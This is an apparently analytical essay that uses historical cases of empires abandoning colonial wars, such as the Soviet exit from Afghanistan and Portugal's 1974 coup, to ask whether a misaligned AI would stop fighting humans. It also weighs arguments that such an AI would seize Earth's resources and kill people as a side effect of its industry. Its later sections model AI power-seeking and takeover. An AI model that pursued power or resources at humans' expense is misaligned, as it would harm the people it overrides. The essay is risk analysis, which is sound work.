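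Kalinovsky (2014), in *Leaving Afghanistan*, writes that "the logic of sunk costs" kept prolonging the war, but he gives most weight to the belief that Soviet military, economic and political power could still accomplish something there. That belief is a different kind of mistake from honoring sunk costs, because a leader who is too hopeful about the next year may be correctly following the rule for when to stop but using wrong estimates.

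Reputation and hope also reinforced each other. A fear of humiliation justifies fighting on only if the fighting makes humiliation less likely, and for years Soviet leaders thought it would. In the 10-point row of the earlier table, another year of war brings an expected gain of 10, while the same effort elsewhere brings 15. Suppose that the collapse of the allied government would add a reputational loss of 20. If leaders think another year of fighting will reduce the chance of collapse by 50 percentage points, the expected gain rises from 10 to 20, and they should stay. If they think it will reduce the chance by only 10 points, the gain rises to just 12, and they should leave.

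They thought so partly because their subordinates told them so. Advisers in Kabul were in effect assessing their own work, and Kalinovsky thinks this made their reports too positive. When the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked whether the army could at least close the Afghan border to weapons, Marshal Sergei Sokolov apparently said it could. But in March 1984 he told Soviet advisers in Afghanistan that "at the current moment we cannot do it". From 1980 until 1987 the Politburo kept hearing that problems remained but progress was being made, which was always a reason to stay a bit longer.

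Rival agencies made this worse. The KGB and the army backed different Afghan factions and gave the leadership conflicting advice, and the Afghan communists learned to play the two agencies off against each other. Braithwaite is more forgiving of Gorbachev than Kalinovsky is. He thinks three years was not particularly long for negotiating an end to such a war, given the commitments Gorbachev had inherited.

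Gorbachev might have got better terms for leaving Afghanistan if he had acted sooner. At their Geneva summit in November 1985, President Reagan spoke to him of "the mutual withdrawal of all outside forces", according to the National Security Archive (2019). Jack Matlock, who was then on Reagan's staff, later told Kalinovsky that the United States would have stopped arming the rebels if the Soviet army had left. Gorbachev did not take up the offer, because he did not yet trust the Americans and had no plan of his own. Matlock's recollection doesn't prove that a deal was available in 1985, but the terms were worse by 1988, when the United States insisted on continuing to supply the rebels.

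### What Gorbachev wanted more

In July 1987, Gorbachev came away from talks with Najibullah deeply disappointed, and by then most of the Politburo was willing to see the Afghan communists reduced to a minor role in a future government. Relations with the United States were also improving quickly that year, and Gorbachev wanted to build on that, which leaving Afghanistan would help him do.

In terms of the rule, the expected gain from another year of war had fallen and the value of the alternative had risen. Tad Daley, a RAND analyst whom Kalinovsky quotes, similarly thought that the tangible costs of the occupation had not changed dramatically, but that the new leaders saw them differently. The war seemed a greater burden once it stood in the way of better relations with the West.

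Those relations mattered to Gorbachev partly because of his plans at home. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Soviet Lessons of Afghanistan Assure Pullout Will Go On* (November 1988) described all other Soviet policies as subordinate to his reforms. Gorbachev found that a colonial-style war hindered his effort to end the confrontation with the West, much as de Gaulle had found that one hindered his plans for a modern army and a leading place in Europe.

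Savranskaya and Blanton (2009) describe how the withdrawal then proceeded in *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989*. Shevardnadze privately gave the Americans a timetable in September 1987, and Gorbachev announced the withdrawal on 8 February 1988. The Geneva Accords, which the United Nations had spent six years helping to negotiate, provided a legal framework for it in April, and the first troops left in May.

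The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan nearly stalled at the end. In January 1989 Shevardnadze, usually a reformer, joined the conservative head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, in asking to leave some troops behind to protect Najibullah. The military leadership wanted everyone out, and Gorbachev sided with them. On 15 February General Boris Gromov followed the last of his men on foot across the bridge into Soviet Uzbekistan.

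Najibullah's army defeated a major attack on the city of Jalalabad that spring, and his government outlived the Soviet Union, although many Soviet officials had expected him to fall within months. His government fell in April 1992, after Russia had stopped sending aid. Soviet leaders had apparently overestimated both what their troops could achieve and how badly things would go without them. But Najibullah may have survived only because the extra years had given his army time to grow.

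### Whose tool the letters were

The letters that Gorbachev read out in October 1985 are the best evidence that public feeling reached the Politburo. In 1981 the Politburo had already discussed what to do about letters from the families of dead soldiers, and had decided to keep sensitive details off the soldiers' gravestones. By April 1985 Chernyaev was writing in his diary of a "torrent of letters" about the war. The writers now signed their names, which earlier writers had often not done. One general wrote that he could not explain to his subordinates why they were in Afghanistan.

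Gorbachev chose which letters to read and when. Chernyaev thought reading them aloud raised the emotional tension in the room, which made it harder for anyone to defend the war. The leadership also decided how much the public would learn. In July 1985 Soviet television showed its first footage of fighting in Afghanistan, which lasted two and a half minutes, and the censors approved looser rules for newspapers that month. Kalinovsky concludes that public pressure never forced Gorbachev to act between 1985 and the start of the withdrawal. He thinks Gorbachev used what pressure there was to gain room for manoeuvre and to forestall conservative critics.

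The historian Yaacov Ro'i gives public opinion more weight in *The Bleeding Wound*. He argues that it had begun to turn against the war by the mid-1980s, and that the war became a catalyst for the collapse of the Soviet state. In 1992 and 1993, he and a small team surveyed 221 veterans, 229 other people across the former Soviet Union and 266 emigrants to Israel.

These surveys are valuable because there was little free polling during the war, but they are not conclusive evidence of what the public thought in 1985. The samples were not representative, and the respondents already knew that the war had failed and the Soviet Union had collapsed. Ro'i himself writes that until about 1989 most Soviet citizens were afraid to express opinions and hesitant even to form them, so public opinion seems unlikely to have forced the Politburo to act in 1985 or 1987.

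Ro'i thinks the war helped to destroy the Soviet Union, which Kalinovsky doubts. A war can ruin a government's standing even if the people who hate the war have no power to stop it, so Ro'i could be right about the collapse even if Kalinovsky is right about the withdrawal.

Public opinion probably mattered more once the troops were leaving. In August 1987 the party newspaper Pravda printed letters about the neglect of veterans and admitted that the press had been unprepared to cover the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Veterans Face Scorn, Pravda Says* (1987). By 1989 the press was publishing articles sharply critical of the war. When the rebels attacked Jalalabad that March, Shevardnadze and Kryuchkov wanted to send Soviet aircraft to help Najibullah, and Gorbachev refused. Kalinovsky points out that even a limited operation could have made Gorbachev look like a hypocrite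 at home and damaged his new relations abroad. His own decision to open up the press had made it somewhat harder for the Soviet Union to return to the war, as a law passed by Congress had made it hard for the United States to go back to Vietnam.

### Whom the Soviet leaders answered to

Gorbachev had no voters to fear, but he couldn't order the army home on his own. He needed the agreement of the Politburo, where conservatives could use a disaster in Kabul against him, and he carefully prepared the party congress for a change of course. The army could have obstructed him, as the French army had obstructed de Gaulle, but its commanders mostly wanted to leave. The KGB was a bigger obstacle. Kalinovsky thinks Gorbachev kept supporting Najibullah even after the troops had left partly because Najibullah's friends in Moscow were important to Gorbachev's political survival.

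Soviet aid to allies abroad continued until the economic crisis of 1990 and 1991, so a lack of money explains the end of the aid but not the earlier troop withdrawal. The new Russian government under Boris Yeltsin had little money to give and felt no obligation to Najibullah, whom Yeltsin had opposed supporting since 1990. Yeltsin had no need to defend the record of the leaders who had started the war, so he could end the commitment far more easily than Gorbachev.

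The Soviet war in Afghanistan shows that rulers can turn to other aims without pressure from voters, though one war can't show whether autocracies in general give up wars as readily as democracies do. Such rulers can also face pressure to keep fighting. The Soviet Union stayed in Afghanistan partly to reassure its allies and to justify the deaths of its soldiers. A misaligned AI without those two pressures might find it easier than Gorbachev did to stop a fight that was no longer worth the effort. It would first need to want something else more and have a reason to think that the fight was getting in the way.

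## Whether giving up a war requires a public at home

According to the military writer Edward Katzenbach, whom Mack quotes, Mao Zedong believed that countries with parliaments could not bear a long war of attrition. Rising costs would turn the public against the war, and competition between parties would make continuing it politically disastrous. If Mao was right, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan was an exception, and an AI with no parliament or public would have little reason to give up a war as the empires did.

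### A war that never comes first

Mack thinks the kind of war matters more than the kind of government. If rebels can't invade the home country, the stronger side is fighting a limited war, and ministries, parties and interest groups keep competing for the money and soldiers the war uses. A war for survival stops most of that competition. Britain, for example, suspended elections during the Second World War and formed a coalition government.

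Dictatorships also have to divide up money and soldiers, so Mack expects the same quarrels there, though mostly within the ruling elite. When he was writing, the record did not obviously support him. Democracies had given up Indochina, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Palestine and Indonesia, while the Soviet Union had crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack replies that Soviet troops won too quickly for the costs to build up, and that Soviet leaders had a lot at stake because they feared demands for national independence would spread to their other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union itself.

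This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because if a strong power refuses to abandon a war, a defender can always say that it must have cared more than it seemed to. Mack acknowledges this. He offers a framework for studying cases and warns against forcing them to fit a model.

### Portugal and the coup of 1974

Portugal was a good test of Mack's argument because it was a dictatorship, and it was still fighting rebels in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau long after stronger empires had left Africa. Engelhardt (1992), in *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency*, writes that by 1968 Portugal was spending 6 per cent of its national income on these wars, twice the share that the United States was spending in Vietnam. He also writes that Portugal's losses, relative to population, were five times as great as American losses there.

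Mack found that the Portuguese elite was divided, as he had expected. Some still believed in a Portuguese Africa, while younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and knew that this would mean ending the wars. Ordinary people could not protest openly, but thousands emigrated to richer European countries.

Portugal also had an unusual economic reason to stay. French and British companies could keep making money in colonies after independence. But foreign companies increasingly dominated the main businesses in Portugal's colonies, so Portugal's profits depended on political control. If it left, it would also lose its claim to Angola's oil.

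In April 1974, after Mack had finished the article, army officers overthrew the dictatorship. The new president, General António de Spínola, offered the colonies more autonomy if they stayed within a Portuguese nation. Neither the settlers nor the rebels would accept this, and the new government soon dropped the condition. Mack added a conclusion citing the coup as support for his argument.

The coup supports his claim that a dictatorship can't keep a long war out of its own politics. But Portugal's leaders never decided that Europe mattered more than Africa. Engelhardt points out that disillusioned veterans of the African wars led the coup, and he thinks the costs may not have affected the leaders' decisions. Portugal gave up the wars because its army removed those leaders.

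For that to happen to an AI, it would need subordinates who suffered from the war and could overthrow whoever was running the war. Human helpers or other AI systems might do that, but copies of the AI with the same goals probably would not. The Soviet withdrawal required less, because the leaders came to want something else more than the war.

Mack doubts that leaders change their minds in this way. He writes that they give in "because they have no choice", after rival groups have worn them down. A single AI might have many aims but no rival groups to force it to compare the war with its other projects. But it could make that comparison without anyone stopping it, whereas Gorbachev had to persuade the Politburo. The Soviet case therefore gives stronger support than Mack's theory to the idea that competing aims could be enough to make an AI give up a war.

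Outside pressure can also end a war without opposition from the public at home. The Netherlands fought nationalists in Indonesia until the United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid unless the Dutch settled. Mack doubts that anyone can say much in general about such pressure, because it depends on who needs what from whom at the time.

### Refusing both casualties and brutality

Gil Merom gives the home public a much larger role in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), which covers France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. He argues that powerful states used to win such wars by being brutal enough, and that modern democracies find this very hard. An influential part of society, largely educated and middle-class, objects both to losing soldiers and to the brutality needed to win.

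This forces the government to choose between protecting its soldiers with more firepower, which kills more civilians, and protecting civilians with less, which gets more soldiers killed. Engelhardt describes this problem in Vietnam, where American commanders used heavy firepower to limit their own casualties and turned much of the population against them.

If Merom is right, dictatorships should be better at counterinsurgency, which means defeating armed rebels and controlling the population they live among. Engelhardt compared 25 counterinsurgency wars that five democracies and five other states had fought since 1945. The democracies won 6 of 16 and the other states won 3 of 9, so the two groups did about equally well. But with only nine wars in the second group, one more victory would have raised its share from 33 to 44 per cent.

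Brutality did not guarantee victory in these wars, and some governments won without much of it. The Soviet Union broke resistance in the Baltic states by deporting 665,000 people, or 11 per cent of the population, but it failed in Afghanistan despite very harsh methods. Four of the democracies' six victories were British. In one of these, Malaya, British forces never shelled or bombed inhabited villages.

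Dictatorships did tolerate heavier losses. They won in the Baltic states, Ukraine and Tibet, and in each of those wars they lost more soldiers than the democracies lost in any war except Algeria and the French and American wars in Vietnam. The democracies sometimes left after very light losses. Engelhardt gives the number of soldiers killed for eight of their failures, and in four of them the number is below 650. Britain left Aden after only 57 deaths, although Engelhardt blames Britain's general economic problems for that withdrawal.

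### How the two sides fight

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) argues that the outcome of a war between a stronger and a weaker side depends mainly on how their strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect strategy mainly targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war. The stronger side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians.

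He expects the stronger side to win if both sides choose the same approach, because nothing then reduces its advantage. If they choose different approaches, he expects the war to drag on and the weaker side to win.

| | Weaker side fights in the open | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger side attacks armed forces** | Stronger side wins | Weaker side wins |
| **Stronger side attacks civilians** | Weaker side wins | Stronger side wins |

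Arreguín-Toft tested this on wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and kept the wars in which that figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The ratio was about 50 for the United States and North Vietnam.

Stronger sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and weaker sides won 63 per cent of the wars in which the approaches differed. Wars with different approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for wars with the same approach.

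Arreguín-Toft disagrees with Mack, arguing that being much stronger does not make a state care less about winning. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics because it thought the sea route to India depended on southern Africa, and American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility. He also argues that Mack's theory can't explain why some lopsided wars end quickly while others drag on, or why weaker sides have won more often over time.

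Mack has a fair answer to the objection about caring, since he had already written that powerful interests short of survival could keep a state in a war. He has more trouble explaining the change over time, but Arreguín-Toft's theory also seems to explain only part of it. The share of wars in which the two sides used different approaches rose from 5.9 per cent in 1800–1849 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–1998, an increase of 16.3 percentage points. Weaker sides won 63 per cent of those wars and 24 per cent of the others, so the shift should have raised their overall success rate by 0.163 × (63 − 24), or about 6 points.

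The actual rise was probably larger. *Why Irregulars Win* (Ballow, 2016) cites Max Boot's count of 443 irregular wars since 1775. Guerrillas and other irregular forces won 25.5 per cent of them, but 40.3 per cent of those since 1945. Boot and Arreguín-Toft did not count the same wars, so the comparison is rough.

Mack and Arreguín-Toft disagree less than they seem to. Arreguín-Toft accepts that public opinion drove the United States out of Vietnam, but he thinks such pressure matters only once victory is taking longer than expected. Strategy may largely determine how long a war lasts, and competing aims may determine whether the stronger side will put up with that length.

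The most worrying case for humans is in the bottom right of the table, where the stronger side attacks civilians and guerrillas lose. Arreguín-Toft thinks barbarism can defeat guerrillas but backfires on anyone who wants lasting political control, as French torture did in Algeria. An AI that wanted obedient human workers might have the same problem, but one that only wanted people out of the way would not, and it would have no middle class at home to object.

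### Three larger comparisons

Comparing democracies and autocracies directly can mislead because they tend to fight different kinds of wars. Democracies usually fight rebels abroad by choice, while most autocracies face rebellions at home. Russia, for example, faced more than 20 insurgencies in the last century and suppressed the vast majority, according to War on the Rocks, but many were on territory it considered its own.

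Suppose that all governments lose half their wars abroad and a fifth of their wars at home. If democracies fight 80 per cent of their wars abroad and autocracies fight 20 per cent, democracies will lose 44 per cent of all their wars and autocracies 26 per cent. Democracies would look much worse at fighting rebels even though the type of government made no difference.

In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, Lyall (2010) used a new dataset of insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and a method called matching to compare democracies with autocracies in otherwise similar circumstances. He found no relationship between democracy and either who won or how long the war lasted. He also noted that most earlier studies had examined only democracies, so they could not show that democracies did worse than autocracies.

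In *Casualties, regime type and the outcomes of wars of occupation* (2016), Matthew Wells looked only at wars of occupation over the same two centuries. These wars are closer to the cases of France, the United States and the Soviet Union. Wells found that democracies were no more likely to lose than autocracies, but consistently gave up after significantly fewer casualties.

Asal, Deloughery and Sin (2016), in *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency*, separated two aspects of democracy, procedure (such as competitive elections) and inclusion (how open the political system is to the different groups in the population). Neither had any effect on its own, but countries that had both lost significantly more often. Asal and colleagues think inclusive democracies are less willing to be as ruthless as winning requires, which is close to Merom's argument.

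### How all three results can be true

Lyall's average for all democracies could easily hide the effect that Asal and colleagues found, because many democracies since 1800 have shut large groups out of politics. Suppose that autocracies and exclusive democracies lose 30 per cent of their wars while inclusive democracies lose 50 per cent. If only one democracy in five is inclusive, democracies as a whole will lose 34 per cent. That is 4 points more than autocracies, a difference that is very hard to detect in a few hundred wars.

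The results of Lyall and Wells are also compatible, because one government can leave a war after fewer deaths than another without leaving it any sooner. Suppose that a democracy and an autocracy each lose a war of occupation by withdrawing after six years. If the democracy has lost 100 soldiers a month and the autocracy 300, the democracy gives up after 7,200 deaths and the autocracy after 21,600. The results may also differ partly because Lyall did not limit himself to occupations.

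Governments also differ in which rebellions they have to fight. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight* reports that insurgencies are less likely to break out under the kinds of political institutions associated with providing public goods. If such governments prevent the easier rebellions and fight only the hard ones, their record will understate their ability. Matching can correct for this only if the researcher has measured the right differences beforehand.

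Together, these studies indicate that giving up a war probably does not require a public at home. Autocracies lose wars of occupation about as often as democracies do. A public seems to affect how many deaths a government will accept before it leaves, and an inclusive public may also limit how brutal the government can be.

The autocracies' tolerance for casualties may be a poor guide to how an AI would respond to losses. A dictator can ignore dead soldiers partly because other people bear the loss. An AI would be losing its own equipment, so it might give up sooner than a dictator would unless it could replace that equipment easily.

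### Settlers who could not simply go home

Settlers often fight on when the government at home wants to leave. Independence under majority rule would end their political and economic dominance, so they have much more at stake than that government does. Mack describes settlers as extremely loyal to the mother country until they think it is deserting them, and then ready to break away. Settlers in Algeria failed when the generals' revolt collapsed in 1961. In Rhodesia, where fewer than a quarter of a million whites ruled about four million Africans, the settlers declared independence from Britain in 1965.

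Britain protested but did not send troops. Mack argues that a successful break of this kind turns an asymmetric war into a struggle for survival for both sides. The settlers no longer debate whether to fight, only how. They may then be more dangerous than the empire was, despite being far weaker, because almost nothing restrains their use of force.

Even so, the white Rhodesians did not fight to the end. In 1979, after 14 years of self-declared independence, their leaders accepted majority rule in a settlement negotiated in London. By then white emigration was high, and South Africa, on which Rhodesia depended for fuel and weapons, had pressed for a deal. The settlement reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the new parliament's lower house for whites. This guarantee was due to last only seven years, and the new government abolished the seats in 1987.

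This fits a pattern Ballow found in 17 irregular conflicts since the Second World War. Internal wars between equally motivated sides were often long, bloody and costly, and most ended in negotiations.

The Rhodesian settlers were fighting to keep their rule and their way of life, but most could expect to survive losing both, and many could move to South Africa or Britain. Most of Algeria's settlers moved to France in 1962. Mack thought at the time he wrote that Portuguese settlers might try to copy Rhodesia, but in Mozambique that threat disappeared when large numbers of whites left for Portugal and South Africa. Because many settlers could leave, they are an imperfect model of an agent with nowhere to go. Their experience suggests that losing power can be bearable if it does not also mean death.

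In *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993), the political scientist Ian Lustick compared Britain in Ireland, France in Algeria, and Israel in the West Bank and Gaza to study how settlement affects the home country's politics. He describes two thresholds that a state crosses as it absorbs a territory. Before the first, a government that proposes to leave risks only losing office. After the first, it also risks a coup or a civil war that threatens the political system itself. After the second, people take it for granted that the territory belongs to the state, and no ambitious politician suggests leaving.

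Lustick argues that Algeria had crossed the first threshold but not the second. The French could still discuss leaving, but trying to leave brought down the Fourth Republic and nearly brought down the Fifth. De Gaulle's stronger presidency helped make withdrawal survivable again. On this account, whether a government leaves depends partly on the burden of the war, but also on whether the government can consider leaving and survive the decision.

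A single AI might survive a decision to withdraw more easily than France did, since it would have no settlers or rebellious generals. But if it treated control over humans as something it must never give up, rather than as one aim to weigh against others, it could fail to consider withdrawing, and mounting losses would not change its mind. A group of AI systems could also fail to get past Lustick's first threshold if some of them would turn on the others over a withdrawal.

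### Other aims when survival is at stake

The evidence from states suggests that an agent without a public could give up a war to pursue other aims, as long as its survival did not depend on winning. France, Portugal and the Soviet Union could all pursue their plans in Europe or seek better relations with the West whether or not the rebels won. But if an undefeated enemy could later destroy the stronger side, all of that side's other aims would depend on winning too.

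In the 10-point row of the earlier table, another year of war brings an expected gain of 10, and the same effort elsewhere brings 15, so the state leaves. Now suppose that the state's other plans are worth 1,000 units in total, and that leaving creates a risk, r, that the enemy will one day destroy the state and all those plans. If another year of fighting would remove that risk, its expected gain is

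G = 10 + 1,000 × r

The state should keep fighting if G is more than 15, which happens if the risk is above half a percentage point. If its other plans are worth 10,000, a risk of one-twentieth of a percentage point is enough.

Other aims therefore make a state more willing to leave a war, unless the war could threaten its survival, in which case they make it more willing to keep fighting. De Gaulle's ambitions for France gave him a reason to leave Algeria because the FLN couldn't stop him from pursuing them in Europe. An AI with far larger ambitions would have more to gain by turning to other projects, but it would also tolerate less risk from the humans it stopped fighting.

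## The view that a misaligned AI would not leave humans alone

An AI that had stopped fighting humans could still kill them, even if they posed no risk to it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, think this would probably happen if someone built an AI much smarter than people, because the AI would use up the Earth for some purpose of its own. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain that the book's title is a warning that does not claim complete certainty, like one someone might shout at a friend who is about to drink poison.

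### Taking both

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, responds to the common argument that an AI would have no reason to bother with humans because space holds far more energy and material than Earth. He answers that an AI completely indifferent to people "can just harvest both". It would compare the energy it could get from Earth's plants and animals with the energy needed to collect it, regardless of how much more the Sun offers.

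The take-both argument undercuts one of the two reasons for leaving a war, having something better to do, which is also the motive that best explains the French and Soviet withdrawals. In the 14-point row of the earlier table, the state leaves because the other project would gain it 3 units and the war only 2. With enough capacity for both, it would gain all 5, so it would keep fighting. In the 10-point row, the war is a loss in itself, so the state would leave even with spare capacity. The argument therefore gives no reason to keep fighting to an AI for which the fight is a loss in itself.

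Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the argument. They divide the universe into regions and give an agent a score that depends on how each region ends up. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing there affects its score. Actions in a region can use up or produce resources. They show that if the agent can take resources from such a region, gaining at least as many as it uses, and those resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, then every best plan involves taking them.

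The proof also covers an agent that cares a little about humans. Suppose an AI can score 50 without touching the region where humans live, and 55 if it also uses the resources there. If wrecking the region could lose it at most 3, it still takes the resources, because 55 − 3 is more than 50. If it could lose 6, the proof no longer applies. So even slight concern for humans could protect them if the AI had very little to gain from their region.

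The energy gained from consuming the biosphere might indeed be small. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, equal to ten days of sunlight. The living matter on all of Earth's land holds roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules. An AI that had captured the Sun's whole output would collect that much in about 40 millionths of a second. The biosphere would be much more useful to an AI whose industry was still small and on Earth, so this danger to humans would be greatest early on.

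### Dying without a war

Soares argues, second, that an AI could kill everyone without attacking anyone. It might build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures all its light. According to *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015), the Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷. But a complete sphere would take Earth's share too, and Soares expects life on Earth to freeze as a result.

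Heat from industry on Earth could do the same damage sooner and with less exotic technology. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used simple models to estimate that an Earth-like planet would stay habitable for 1,000 years or less if its energy use kept growing by about 1 per cent a year. The estimate applies to any energy source, because using energy always produces waste heat.

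Growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies energy use by about 21,000 over 1,000 years. The same increase takes about a century at 10 per cent a year, and just over 14 years if energy use doubles every year. The limit set by heat applies only to energy used on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that computers may be easier to run and cool in space, so an AI might move much of its industry there before Earth became too hot.

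A misaligned AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still have to start on Earth. According to *Can the AI be satisfied*, humans would likely die "just by being at ground zero", even if the AI did not see them as a threat. The easiest way to reach those solar systems might be to mine the Earth first.

Some critics of Soares and Yudkowsky accept this part of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that climate damage from rapid industrial growth was more plausible and more important than a Dyson sphere. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he and Christiano doubt that AIs would lack this motive.

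### The billionaire and the $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that an AI would need a reason to want to leave humans enough sunlight, even though it would give up very little by doing so. He estimates that leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth would reduce the AI's income by 4.5 parts in ten billion. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would not send $77 to a stranger just because he was rich.

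Yudkowsky says he means the comparison narrowly and is not claiming that Arnault has never done any good. He is answering people who want AI developed quickly and say the size of the solar system will keep humans safe even from an AI that doesn't care about them. An AI that did care would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

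Yudkowsky argues that humans could pay for their sunlight only if what they produced with it were worth more to the AI than what the AI could produce with the same sunlight. Trade between people usually benefits both sides, but that assumes neither side would gain more by getting rid of the other and taking its land. After cars arrived, horses could still work, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

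The comparison with Arnault is weakest on motive. Christiano points out that people spend small amounts on all kinds of things, including protecting nature and respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI had even a faint wish to keep humans alive, it would matter that doing so takes few resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, that an AI would have to care about humans in the right way. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI with a similar fondness for humans might alter them to suit its own tastes, or keep digital copies of them in a simulation. This is a good reason not to expect a pleasant future from a slightly friendly AI, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because people survive in some of the outcomes they describe.

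### Why the AI would want more

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate aims, such as surviving and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. Their argument therefore doesn't require knowing what an AI's final goal would be. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would each benefit from more electricity and from having fewer rivals who could take it or switch the AI off. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, calls a type of strategy convergent if it looks best for at least 90 per cent of the goals under consideration, but describes this threshold as arbitrary.

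*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for part of this claim. It treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes and assumes that we know nothing about what the agent wants. Suppose one choice lets an agent pick any of three outcomes, while another leads only to a fourth. Each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it will prefer the choice with more options.

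But many real choices can't be ranked by how much power they give. An agent that wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes needs different powers from one that wants to reach a few excellent ones. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less about one with many strong rivals, where seeking more power is risky and may mean giving up other good things.

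Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would accept any topping that anyone else suggested, so each person has complete power over the order. Humans would be very unlikely to defer like this to an AI that was building over their farmland.

Even if power would help an AI, the AI might not do whatever it takes to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument that humanity will lose everything has to show that many AIs would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

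Thorstad doubts that flaws in training would produce agents so unconcerned about people, partly because language models understand morality well. When he asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a more powerful AI, because one that planned to seize power would have good reason to give the same answer. But his distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences is sound. Soares's argument about a completely indifferent AI still stands, but the distinction makes it less obvious that a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent.

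Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to favour AIs that pursue their goals relentlessly. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Commercial pressure is a good reason to expect persistent AIs, since customers will pay for systems that solve hard problems. But customers also want systems that respect limits, so this pressure alone doesn't show that persistent AIs would be indifferent to people.

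### What the chimpanzees show

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chimpanzees fits the take-both argument well, because people who already have plenty of land can keep it and still clear the forest where a weaker species lives.

The comparison works less well as a prediction of extinction. Both species of chimpanzee still exist, partly because some humans have paid to protect them. Soares similarly says that horses survive in large numbers because people like having them around. The comparison therefore supports his claim that survival would depend on the AI caring, but also shows that partial and inconsistent caring can sometimes be enough.

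Humanity is also made up of many agents, and no one can decide for all of them. A farmer who needs a field may clear a forest that most people would prefer to keep. A single AI could decide once to leave an area alone and keep to that decision everywhere. Many competing AIs would be more like humanity, because any one of them could take the land that the others had spared.

### Leaving the war and leaving the land

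When the French left Algeria for France, Algerians took over the farms and cities. An AI, however, would begin on Earth, with its power stations and factories among people. It could stop every attack and still take people's land to build on, so those people would gain little from the peace.

The closest parallel in the imperial cases is France's nuclear testing in the Sahara, which continued after France made peace with Algeria. But the Evian Accords set a time limit on the tests, and France accepted the limit because it wanted an agreement. An AI that needed nothing from humans would have no reason to accept such a limit.

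Yudkowsky prefers the example of the European colonization of the Americas. The Europeans could have traded peacefully and left the Native Americans their land, but he notes that the land could be worth more to them than the trade. This is a better model than Vietnam for an AI that wants Earth's resources, because the United States could leave Vietnam without giving up any land it needed, while settlers who wanted farmland had to keep the land they took.

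However, Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks it unlikely that humans would die passively as a side effect of explosive industrial growth, because they would fight back. An AI that had lost interest in fighting but kept building over people's land could therefore end up in another war. The FLN had no such reason to keep attacking France after 1962, because the French had left Algeria.

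### If the AI is not far ahead

Much of Soares and Yudkowsky's case assumes an AI so superior that humans can neither stop it nor offer it anything. The take-both argument works only if the AI has spare capacity. An AI with a limited supply of chips and a few factories would have to choose between projects, as France did, and might do better to leave humans alone for now. It would be unable to build a Dyson sphere, and although it could still pollute rivers and clear forests, as ordinary companies do, governments might be able to stop it.

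The comparison with Arnault also fails for a weaker AI. He can ignore a stranger who asks for $77, but he has good reason to pay the people who supply his electricity. An AI that relied on humans to run power stations and repair machines would have a selfish reason to keep them alive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade with humans is a reasonable expectation only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

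More resources and fewer rivals would help a weak AI as well as a strong one. But Tarsney's argument implies that a weak AI would have less reason to try to seize resources, because it would be more likely to fail and might lose good options it already had.

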